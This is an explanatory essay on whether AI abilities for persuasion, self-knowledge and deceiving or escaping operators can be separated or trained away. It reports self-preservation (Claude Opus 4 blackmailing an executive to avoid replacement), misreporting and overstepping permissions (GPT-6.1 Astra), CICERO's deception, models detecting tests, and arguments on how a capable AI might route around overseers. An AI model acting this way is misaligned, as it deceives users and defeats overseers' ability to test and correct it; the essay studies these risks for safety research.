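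The best available evidence suggests that different abilities for reasoning about people overlap inside a model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) searches for the units that matter most for theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, and tests how switching them off affects pragmatic reasoning. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as when "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window. The paper concludes that the two abilities share some units. A model without those units might be worse at manipulation, but it would also be worse at understanding ordinary requests. Wu and colleagues found a similar overlap when they disturbed the weights that mattered most for false-belief tasks.

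The same overlap would be a problem for gradient routing, which also needs labels. Because of absorption, the labels need not be complete, so developers could try labelling only the texts that most obviously teach manipulation. Deleting the reserved weights might then remove some techniques but, as with filtering, the rest of the network would still have learned about people from ordinary writing. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a wanted and an unwanted capability overlap heavily, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

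Cloud and colleagues suggest that when developers need to keep a module, they could instead monitor it and restrict what the model may do whenever the module becomes strongly active. This would not make the model any less capable, but it would work only if the module were active whenever the model used the capability. Absorption makes that more likely but does not guarantee it.

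## Whether an AI can be trained not to notice that deceiving or escaping its operators would help it

Developers who can't remove a model's ability to deceive people could try to train it never to think of deceiving its operators. They would watch for outputs or internal activity that suggest deception, then adjust the weights to make these rarer. Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) after conversations with researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think this had a decent chance of working. He argues that the training could look successful while a system is weak, then fail as the system gets better at solving problems in general. He uses deception as his example, but the same argument applies to any forbidden act that would be useful to the system, including escape.

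### Harmless methods and a forbidden conclusion

In general terms, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has objectives, even if they are as small as finishing the task in hand.
2. In some situations, deceiving the operators would advance those objectives. This is a fact about the world, whatever the system's habits of thought.
3. The system is good at finding helpful facts and using them.
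4. Training against deceptive thoughts affects the forms those thoughts took during training.
5. General methods of thinking can reach the same fact in unfamiliar forms.

If all five hold, a system whose methods keep improving becomes more and more likely to discover that deceiving or escaping its operators would help it, and to act on that discovery, despite its training.

In this argument, an AI deceives its operators because it looks for ways around obstacles and the operators are sometimes the obstacle, not because it has a mischievous impulse that training could weaken. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of an AI that saves some merchants money by finding a way to cut a middleman out of a delivery network. They expect an AI with the same abilities to find a way around an overseer who is slowing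 it down.

The fourth and fifth premises depend on how much of good thinking consists of restating problems. A mathematician can turn a question about walking over the bridges of a city into a question about dots and lines, and solve it without thinking about bridges again. An AI might restate a problem about its operators in terms that don't mention people. If it has been trained to avoid thoughts about fooling reviewers, the restated problem may not trigger that aversion. Developers could try to extend the aversion to abstract problems, but Soares points out that this might make the system worse at strategy games or at routing traffic through a network, because those problems can have the same form. A system can learn to avoid one familiar kind of thought and stay almost as capable, but training it not to combine useful methods in new ways would severely limit what it could do.

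Soares argues that a strong tendency to deceive can appear without a slight one first, even though gradient training changes a network in small steps. The separate methods that deception requires can develop slowly on unrelated problems, then serve deception the first time they are combined. Suppose a plan succeeds only if all ten of its reasoning steps do. A system that gets each step right half the time completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it about once in three. Testers who looked only for completed deceptions would see almost nothing until late. Measuring the steps separately would give them more warning, but they would have to know which steps to measure.

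For the same reason, Soares puts little weight on good behaviour in weak systems. He compares them to people who would never stab a hundred civilians in a line but may still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. An aversion to a concrete act doesn't always extend to an abstract plan with the same result.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why a system whose direct route was blocked would turn to something so abstract when more mundane workarounds should be easier to find. Soares called this a fine question and left it open. A mundane workaround might be to leave a problem out of a report on the grounds that the report should be short. Developers could foresee many such excuses and train against them, so the argument is most worrying for systems already good at abstract reasoning.

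### Hiding the shape of the Earth

Soares and Yudkowsky compare hiding an advantage from an AI to hiding the fact that the Earth is round. Developers could train a weak AI on text in which everyone who discusses the Earth's shape believes it is flat, and the AI might come to believe it too. But the belief would be hard to maintain as the AI became better at reasoning, because the Earth's roundness affects many other things it could observe.

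Their example is Eratosthenes, who worked in Alexandria in the third century BCE and calculated the Earth's circumference from shadows. His own account is lost, but *The Two Earths of Eratosthenes* (Carman and Evans, 2015) describes the method as the later Greek writer Cleomedes reported it. At noon on the summer solstice, the Sun was directly overhead at Syene, in the south of Egypt, so an upright rod there cast no shadow. At the same moment in Alexandria, to the north, a rod did cast a shadow, and its angle showed that the Sun was one fiftieth of a circle, or 7.2 degrees, from directly overhead. The cities were 5,000 stades apart (a stade was a Greek unit of distance).

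If the Sun's rays are parallel, lines continued straight down from the two rods meet at the centre of the Earth at the same angle of 7.2 degrees. The road between the cities therefore covers one fiftieth of the way around the Earth, and the whole circumference is

50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stades.

Cleomedes lists the assumptions behind the calculation of the Earth's size (translation reproduced in Pearse 2017, *Cleomedes*). Three are that the two cities lie on the same north–south line, that they are 5,000 stades apart, and that the Sun's rays are parallel. The other two are theorems about angles and arcs. A censor who removed every statement about the size of the Earth from a library would have no reason to remove any of these.

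The example needs one correction, because Eratosthenes's two shadows do not prove that the Earth is a sphere. Kiwi Hellenist's *How Eratosthenes measured the earth. Part 1* (2023) points out that he already had to know this, and that others had discovered it about 150 years before. The shadows would also fit a flat Earth with a nearby Sun, at a height of 5,000/tan 7.2°, or about 39,600 stades. A third measurement could decide between the two explanations. At a place 25,000 stades north of Syene, the Sun would be 36 degrees from overhead if the Earth is round, but only about 32 degrees if it is flat.

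The stars provide another test. Cleomedes reports that Canopus, a very bright star, is invisible from Greece, just reaches the horizon at Rhodes, and rises one forty-eighth of a circle above it at Alexandria. On a flat Earth, Canopus would appear at the same height from all three places if the stars were very far away. The philosopher Posidonius took Rhodes and Alexandria to be 5,000 stades apart and calculated a circumference of 48 × 5,000, or 240,000 stades. Carman and Evans describe a third set of observations, which Cleomedes used to argue against a flat Earth, of constellations that pass overhead at Syene and at a city near the Hellespont. These observations imply a circumference of 300,000 stades. The three figures differ by up to a quarter, but all come from observations that are consistent with a globe.

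Developers would therefore have to hide the shadows and the stars from an AI to keep it from reaching this conclusion, or prevent it from learning trigonometry, and without trigonometry it would be useless for many other purposes. Language models can already make small inferences of this type. For example, GPT-3.5 worked out that an unnamed city was Paris from its distances to other cities.

Soares and Yudkowsky add that a capable mind might notice the censorship. If developers somehow blocked only the conclusion that the Earth is round, the mind could still see that its observations didn't add up, or that its thinking kept stopping at the same point. They note that a tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein find what was wrong with Newton's physics. They doubt that anyone could use methods like today's to build a mind that is excellent at prediction but believes in a flat Earth,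 though they don't claim it is impossible in principle.

The comparison with the shape of the Earth has limits. People saw shadows and stars for thousands of years before anyone concluded that the Earth was round, so a mind may have the evidence long before it draws the conclusion. The Earth is also the same shape for everyone, while the usefulness of deception depends on what a system is trying to do and how its operators respond. The same AI might gain by hiding a mistake from a careless reviewer and lose by hiding it from a careful one. Developers can therefore change whether deception helps an AI.

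### Two ways out

One of the two solutions Soares allows is to make deception no longer help the AI. If honesty really is the best way for the AI to reach each of its objectives, it doesn't matter how often the AI considers deceiving its operators, because the correct conclusion is that deception wouldn't help.

The condition is easy to write down. Let *H* be the value to the system of acting honestly, *S* the value of a deception that succeeds, *F* the value of one that the operators discover, and *p* the probability of success. If *S* is larger than *F*, deception helps only if

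*p* > (*H* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

Suppose *H* is 10, *S* is 15 and *F* is 0. Deception then benefits the system only if its chance of success, *p*, is above two thirds, so operators can remove the incentive by catching at least a third of attempts. But they would have to maintain that rate for every objective the system pursues, and *p* rises as the system gets better at deceiving. It would be safer to give the system objectives that make *S* smaller than *H*, so that even successful deception leaves it worse off. Alignment research mainly aims to find reliable ways to instill such objectives.

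The other solution is to ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage. Soares believes that people who expect deception to be easy to train away are relying on this. He doesn't call it impossible, but thinks it would take a deep understanding of the AI's patterns of thought and how it combines them. Developers would need to recognise the start of a deceptive plan even if every part of it was harmless. He suggests they would probably want to approve the subjects the AI may think about, have it alert them whenever a new combination of methods sharply raised its expected chance of success, and employ many competent people to review the alerts.

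The reviewers would have many alerts to check. A system with 1,000 methods can combine them in 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A small share of these would trigger alerts, but an AI built for research is supposed to find combinations that sharply raise its chance of success, so it would trigger the most alerts when it was doing its best work.

Any block on the AI's thinking would also have to extend to the systems it builds. Soares described an AI that decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. The first AI could leave the block out of the second without having a deceptive thought. Xu suggested that most people who want honest AI hope to train it to report its own thinking faithfully, not only to penalise deception. Soares answered that shallow training in honest reporting would have a similar problem, because the habit of reporting might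 not keep up as the AI's abilities grew.

### Seeing an advantage and acting on it

Both of these solutions aim for an AI that never finds an advantage in deception, either because there is none or because it doesn't notice. But an AI could also have the capability to recognise the advantage without the disposition to act on it. A good auditor, for example, knows how an employee could steal from the company, and could probably do it better than most, but doesn't steal.

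An AI that couldn't recognise when deception or escape would help it would be less useful. Operators may want it to find weaknesses in their security, check other AIs for signs of deception, or warn them that a bonus scheme rewards people for hiding mistakes. All of these tasks require it to recognise when deception would benefit the deceiver.

Soares and Yudkowsky think a disposition not to use such an advantage would be as fragile as ignorance of it. In their view, a false belief makes an AI worse at predicting, and refusing an advantage makes it worse at steering towards its goals, so a sufficiently smart AI will tend to repair both. But evidence counts against a belief that the Earth is flat whatever the believer wants, while no observation counts against a wish to be honest. Passing up a lie makes an AI worse at its task, but it is a mistake only if the AI cares about the task and not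 about honesty. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves hold that steering, unlike prediction, has no single correct answer.

A commenter under Ruthenis's post about general intelligence offered a human example. The commenter, who had done well in mathematics competitions and had many autistic traits, thought that mathematicians of this type often find lying abhorrent but can reason about it perfectly well. They can solve logic puzzles about liars, plan an April Fool's joke, or work out a consistent story to tell the Nazis. Someone replied that autistic people can reason about deception formally but have trouble turning this into social skill because people can't rewrite their own instincts, a limitation that a superintelligent AI might not have. That may be right, but it gives no reason to think that becoming better at lying would make someone want to lie.

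A disposition like the auditor's doesn't limit what the AI is capable of, but if the disposition lasts, it might be enough for operators who worry only about what the AI does during ordinary work.

### Aims that deception would serve

A system with no aims that conflict with its operators' wishes has nothing to gain by deceiving them, however well it reasons. Some sceptics argue that training is unlikely to produce such aims. They have in mind deceptive alignment, in which a model with aims of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue those aims later. The model would need to have aims that reach beyond training and to know that it is in training.

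Let *L* be how far ahead the model's aims reach, and *A* how well it understands its situation. Pretending to share its operators' aims helps the model only if it has both, so the benefit is roughly proportional to *L* × *A*. The slope of this product is *A* with respect to *L* and *L* with respect to *A*. If both start at zero, both slopes are zero, and the benefit of deception doesn't cause gradient training to increase either one. But either could grow for another reason, since an assistant that knows what it is can give better answers about itself, and companies want agents that work on long projects. Once *A* is above zero, increasing *L* makes deception more beneficial to the model.

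The sceptics therefore also point out that a language model learns what people mean by honesty and following directions before anyone trains it to pursue goals. Post-training then only has to direct the model's goals towards concepts it already has, which should be easier than creating a separate goal and hiding it. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) makes a similar point in comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors care directly about their genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith adds that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, so learning the concept early makes it more likely, but not certain, that the model will value honesty.

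This reasoning is much more reassuring about long-range schemes than about the kind of deception described in *Deep Deceptiveness*, which needs only local objectives. An agent told to finish a program by evening may have no plans for next year, but it could still get a better score by hiding a failed test. Copying itself to another computer would seldom help it finish by evening, but escape becomes useful if the agent has a longer project that its operators might interrupt. So if training doesn't produce long-range aims, developers have less reason to worry about escape, but they still have to worry about small deceptions.

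Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, expects companies to want some AIs that pursue results over years. He thinks this differs from wanting something for its own sake over an unlimited future. An AI might work towards a ten-year goal only because it was instructed to, and a copy given other instructions would work towards something else.

Carlsmith also thinks that one ambitious aim isn't enough to make an AI turn against its operators. The AI would weigh the power it might gain against how satisfied it already is, how averse it is to the methods, and how much it would dislike failing. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their book that an AI with many strange drives will probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied. Carlsmith replies that this drive would decide what the AI does only if the AI had almost no reason not to take over. That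 might be true of a superintelligence with countless ways to succeed, but he doubts it would be true of the less powerful systems that could help with alignment research.

### Whether an aversion can become a value

The discussion under *Deep Deceptiveness* centered on whether an AI could come to care about honesty for its own sake. One commenter objected that the imagined AI uses its full intelligence on an engineering problem and none of it on being honest. The commenter argued that if the AI also strongly wanted to be honest, and endorsed that desire when it thought about it, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to remove them. Better reasoning would then make it more honest as well as better at engineering.

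The commenter saw no reason why two competing desires couldn't remain in balance. Suppose an agent values two things in the amounts *A* and *B*, and tries to maximise

log *A* + log *B*.

If the AI has one unit of effort to divide between its two desires, and the amount it gets of each equals the effort spent on it, its best choice is to spend half on each. It would not gain by giving up either desire, because the total is infinitely bad if either amount is zero. This proves that a stable balance is possible, but does not show whether training would produce one.

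The commenter thought a trained aversion might grow into a value, much as people learn to avoid hot stoves. A person who burns a hand comes to dislike touching the stove, and then dislikes even the wish to touch it, because the wish tends to lead to the touch. Another participant answered that deception is much less uniform than touching a stove. Developers would penalise some simple signs of it, and the AI would have to work out what those signs had in common. While doing so, it might decide that its aversions were just obstacles to its task. This participant also thought a ban on deception would be much harder to teach by example than an engineering goal, because the goal is a definite result and the ban covers a huge and irregular class of actions.

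Nobody in the exchange had a reliable method. The commenter who had defended trained values said this failure was possible but not inevitable, and admitted that penalising an AI for deceiving people also penalises it for getting caught. The outcome is uncertain, as people's reactions to ice cream illustrate. Most people enjoy it, but some fully endorse their desire for it and others wish they could get rid of theirs.

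Rewarding honest conduct might work better than punishing deception. If punishment makes it painful to think about deception, checking whether a plan is deceptive is painful too, and a system might learn not to check. This is a conjecture based on how human brains may learn, and it might not hold for language models.

A parallel discussion raised a timing problem. An AI too simple to reflect on its desires can't endorse honesty, but one that can reflect may also discover that its trained desires don't require it to obey. Developers would have to get the desires right before the AI could reason well about them, or keep control of it while it reasoned. Controlling a simple system should be easier, which gives developers some opportunity to try.

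Another commenter proposed that the AI should apply its aversion to deception to its own search for plans. It would reject the plan "find something that works like deception but doesn't count as deception" for the same reason it rejects an ordinary lie. It would then not look for loopholes, though it might still find one by accident.

### Strange motives and reliable refusals

Carlsmith asks how closely an AI's concept of honesty would have to match ours. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it meets, and in a way that leads it to seek power. People's ideas of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and we still trust one another in new situations.

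Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. An image classifier may work very differently from human sight, and people can construct pictures that fool it, but it can still identify most new photographs of cats. Generating the most catlike image possible would be a more demanding test of its concept of a cat, because the search would exaggerate any error in that concept. Carlsmith thinks refusing to deceive is more like classifying photographs. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

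The comparison holds only while the AI isn't searching for exceptions. Suppose it considers a hundred misleading plans, and its sense of honesty catches each one with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the AI considers only one such plan. If one gets through and the AI chooses it as the most useful plan left, the AI has found a mistake in its own sense of honesty. Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and grants that it is one of the two biggest for his approach.

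The other question is how much weight to give the rule against lying. If an AI treats a lie as a loss of 8 points, it will refuse a lie that gains it 5 points but tell one that gains it 12. With an infinite penalty, the AI might never speak, because almost any sentence has a tiny chance of misleading somebody, and an infinite loss multiplied by a tiny chance is still infinite. Carlsmith's best guess is that the weight should be finite, and that developers will have to find a value between these extremes. He also warns that an AI which won't lie may build another AI that will.

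His argument addresses the worry that an AI will recognise that deception would help it and be motivated by that. It requires only that the AI reject deception reliably enough in the situations it encounters, even if it knows deception would help. He expects developers to improve the odds by limiting which harmful options are available and by testing AIs at the ability level they will have in use. Even so, he considers the prospect of relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives "extremely dangerous".

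### Whether useful research would undo the restraint

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed a similar disagreement with Soares in late 2022. His summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), considers a scaled-up language model that developers train to imitate an alignment researcher named Alice. The model would learn mostly by predicting text and then get about ten rounds of reinforcement learning. Karnofsky chose this design because it seemed relatively safe. A perfect imitation of a decent person would behave decently, and nobody would be pushing the AI to get results by any available means.

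Soares was still about 85 per cent confident that the AI would be dangerous or useless. To predict what Alice would do at the limits of human knowledge, the AI would have to learn to step back, ask what it is trying to achieve, and remove obstacles. These habits appear throughout human writing and serve almost any goal. Alice's restraint is harder to learn from examples. She doesn't murder people for research money, but neither would a selfish person who feared prison, so the AI can't tell from her ordinary behaviour which kind of person to imitate.

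He also thought that an AI that had learned a poor way of removing obstacles would fail at its task and could notice the failure, whereas nothing in its work would reveal that it had learned a slightly wrong version of Alice's restraint. This is a better reason to doubt that restraint will last than the comparison with a flat Earth, because it doesn't depend on restraint being a mistake that the AI will correct. It requires only that the AI, in doing original work, keep encountering situations unlike those in training, where an imperfect rule might fail.

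Karnofsky disagreed on two points. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid plainly terrible actions, a much lower standard than having perfect values. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research without reflecting much on its own goals, and so might never get into the strange situations Soares expected. He allowed that someone who had studied the question in more detail could reasonably be about 70 per cent confident in Soares's view.

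Only the second point gave them a prediction to check. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind somewhat if AIs trained by roughly the methods of the time became the main contributors to serious alignment papers, but were still bad at some simple reasoning and showed few signs of examining their goals. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful that this would give a clear signal, because he thought much of the alignment research that others found promising was obviously hopeless.

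## What current models show about persuasion, self-knowledge and staying within limits

In 2022, Soares and Karnofsky were arguing about AIs that did not exist yet. Models have since become persuasive enough, and have enough knowledge of themselves, for researchers to measure both. An AI that could manipulate people without realising that escape would help it would be able to influence what people think or do, but would lack at least one of two other abilities. The first is situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is, who runs it and what circumstances it is in. The second is the ability to infer from this knowledge that being shut down or restricted would keep it from reaching a goal.

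If some systems have one of these abilities without the others, developers have some reason to hope they can keep the three separate. Finding all three in one model is weaker evidence that the abilities can't be separated, since its developers may have trained it on everything.

### How far a conversation with an AI changes people's minds

The largest trials of AI persuasion ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 and later appeared in *Science*. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults chat about political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.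 For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 11.8 percentage points. In the first experiment, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial shift a month later.

A second set of trials, with 18,978 conversations, compared AIs with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were prompted to argue by providing information but had no extra training in persuasion.

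| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | The AIs' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

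If training is as piecemeal as Ng describes, a laboratory could perhaps keep a model weaker at manipulation by never building practice environments for it, but the model may still be quite skilled. General training and a prompt were enough for these models to beat champion debaters in writing, unless their developers had quietly trained them to persuade.

### Training for persuasion and general strength

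In the 2025 trials, larger models were more persuasive, though not by much. The fitted line was roughly

effect = *a* + 1.59 · log₁₀(computing power used in pretraining),

so ten times the computing power adds 1.59 points and a hundred times adds about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. OpenAI's later training therefore made more difference than a hundredfold increase in scale would be expected to make, although nobody outside the company can tell which part of that training was responsible.

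Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training specifically for persuasion. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o picked the one it rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

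This system relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its words, so it does not show that narrow training alone can make a small model a strong persuader. Such a result would be good evidence that persuasion can be separated from general ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models themselves on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

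If the persuasiveness of a model's replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions correlate with it at ρ, then picking the top-rated reply of 12 raises the average by about 1.63ρσ. Selection can't produce a reply that the model would never write, so Llama could already write the more persuasive replies but didn't do so consistently. Part of what looks like a new capability was therefore a change in disposition. The formula also fits the smaller gain among leading commercial models, 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that those models' replies may vary less, which would make σ smaller.

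Better evidence that a small model can persuade comes from an older experiment. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes work by Mishra and colleagues in 2022 on models with no more than 500 million weights, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. The paper gives a donation rate of 67 per cent for a version tailored to donations. A donation rate depends heavily on who is asked and for how much, so it can't be compared with the shifts in opinion. Still, a model this small seems to have been useful for one kind of persuasion, though it probably has little self-knowledge.

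### Persuading with facts

The large models mostly supplied information in these conversations. The 2025 trials compared eight prompts. A plain instruction to be persuasive produced a shift of 8.3 points, and an instruction to use facts and evidence produced 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Giving it information about the person added only 0.43 points. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though the correlation behind this figure is very uncertain (0.76, with a range from 0.05 to 0.99).

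Hackenburg and colleagues tested the explanation directly in the 2026 trials. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

A developer would have trouble isolating this ability to remove it, because it draws on general knowledge and fluent writing, which a model also needs for homework help. Slowing the model down worked, but that restricts how people use the model and leaves the capability intact, so anyone who runs it on their own computers can lift the restriction. However, a model doesn't need self-knowledge to persuade people this way. It could list ten arguments for building more houses even if it had never learned that it runs on a computer.

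This sort of persuasion is not quite manipulation either, because manipulation usually means getting around someone's judgement. But the two overlap, since the most persuasive settings were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a by-product of persuasiveness than its cause. Paid volunteers who chat about housing policy for a quarter of an hour are also easier to persuade than an operator who already suspects the AI.

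### A negotiator confined to a board game

Meta's CICERO, which Meta researchers described in *Science* in 2022, comes closest to a system that can manipulate people but has no knowledge of escape. It played Diplomacy, a game in which seven players control European powers before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. In 40 online games against people, CICERO scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

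CICERO had two main parts. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's own. A language model with 2.7 billion weights, pretrained on internet text and fine-tuned on messages from human games, then wrote messages to fit the chosen moves. Meta had tried to make CICERO honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which it agreed with Germany on a plan against England and then promised to protect England.

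They also describe a game in which CICERO's servers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, CICERO said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A person in its training data might have written that. The planner could not have used the outage, because it represented armies, fleets and provinces but not the computer it ran on.

So CICERO could influence and even deceive people without any sign of the other two abilities. Its engineers arranged this by hand, much as Deep Blue's builders confined it to chess. They built the planner to handle only the game and used the language model only to talk about it. In today's agents, the same network writes the messages, makes the plans, and reads whatever its prompt contains about the computer it is using. CICERO also influenced people only within the game, so it is not an example of a generally manipulative AI that can't think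 about escape.

### Telling a test from real use

Researchers usually measure one part of situational awareness, the ability to recognise a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models working for real users. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five yes-or-no questions about where the record came from. The score for a record is the share of answers that point to a test.

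The researchers then measured how well the scores separated tests from real conversations. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the 12 models, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Anthropic's results rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

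A set of questions that worked well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance, and using the same set for every model lowered scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20. They were measuring capability, and deliberately did not study whether a model considers the possibility of a test when nobody asks.

Some evidence on that disposition suggests that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention it less than 1 per cent of the time, yet they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware. Other researchers have found internal activity that goes with recognising a test, and changing that activity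 changed how safely the models behaved.

Telling tests from real use is also much less than full self-knowledge. The models were judging written records, and they responded partly to style. All six judging models rated conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, although every conversation in that comparison was real. A simple classifier, like a spam filter, might recognise tests fairly well from the same records without knowing that it was a program or being able to persuade anyone.

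The two abilities occur together in the large models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all included in both the 2026 persuasion trials and Li and colleagues' tests. That doesn't mean that one ability depends on the other, just as a general factor in benchmark scores doesn't prove a shared mechanism. Research from 2026 cited by Li and colleagues is more telling. It found that during reinforcement learning aimed only at making it more capable, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being tested. If training for one purpose can produce such reasoning, developers can't prevent it just by not training for it.

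### Working out that a shutdown would defeat a goal

Suppose an agent will finish its task with probability *P* if nobody interferes, and there is a probability *q* that someone stops it first. Its chance of finishing is (1 − *q*)*P*, and preventing the interruption would raise that chance by *qP*. The gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point on a five-minute job with *P* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.001, but 27 points on a year-long project with the same *P* and *q* = 0.3.

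The inference requires only two facts, that the agent is a program and that somebody can stop it, and one short step. Current models can surely take that step when asked, because people have written it down many times. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A model could explain Russell's example without applying it to itself, so it can make the inference without situational awareness. It is harder to imagine a capable model that knew it was a program, knew who could stop it and could plan a long project, but failed to make such a simple inference.

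The clearest examples of models acting on the inference come from invented situations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. In one version, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. It recognised without being asked that replacement would interfere with its work, and used what it knew about the executive to try to prevent it, combining influence and situational awareness with the inference.

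The researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not measure how often this would happen in an office. Whether Claude Opus 4 judged the scenario to be real also seems to have mattered. In another version, it blackmailed the executive 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but 7 per cent when it wrote that this was a test.

Agents at ordinary work usually have less to gain from avoiding interruption. Most of them work on short jobs, where *q* is small, while hiding a failure can benefit them at once. An agent that doesn't try to avoid being stopped may also have seen the advantage and been unmoved by it, or been too weak for an attempt to be worthwhile, and we can't tell which from its conduct alone. Weakness is a real possibility, since METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its progress report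 for June 2026 that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

### Capable models that overstep

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

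This behavior is at least as likely to come from training incentives as from a plan to avoid asking because the user might refuse. If training rewards finished tasks, and stopping to ask sometimes leaves a task unfinished, the model will learn to ask less, whether or not it ever represents the user as an obstacle. Astra's failings are evidence that a model can become more capable and less inclined to stay within limits at the same time. They don't show whether Astra had worked out that restrictions were in its way.

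In July 2026, OpenAI agents went well beyond the limits of an evaluation, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Developers judge such dispositions largely by testing, but the results are less informative if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a tester starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a harmful disposition, and the tests would expose it 95 per cent of the time if the model couldn't recognise them. A clean result then lowers the suspicion to about 0.6 per cent. If the model can recognise the tests and would hide the disposition nine times in ten, the same clean result lowers it only to about 9 per cent. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic's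 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic's case that its models are safe enough also rests partly on what they can't do. The August report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which presumably means skill at acting unnoticed. It then argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review but did not.

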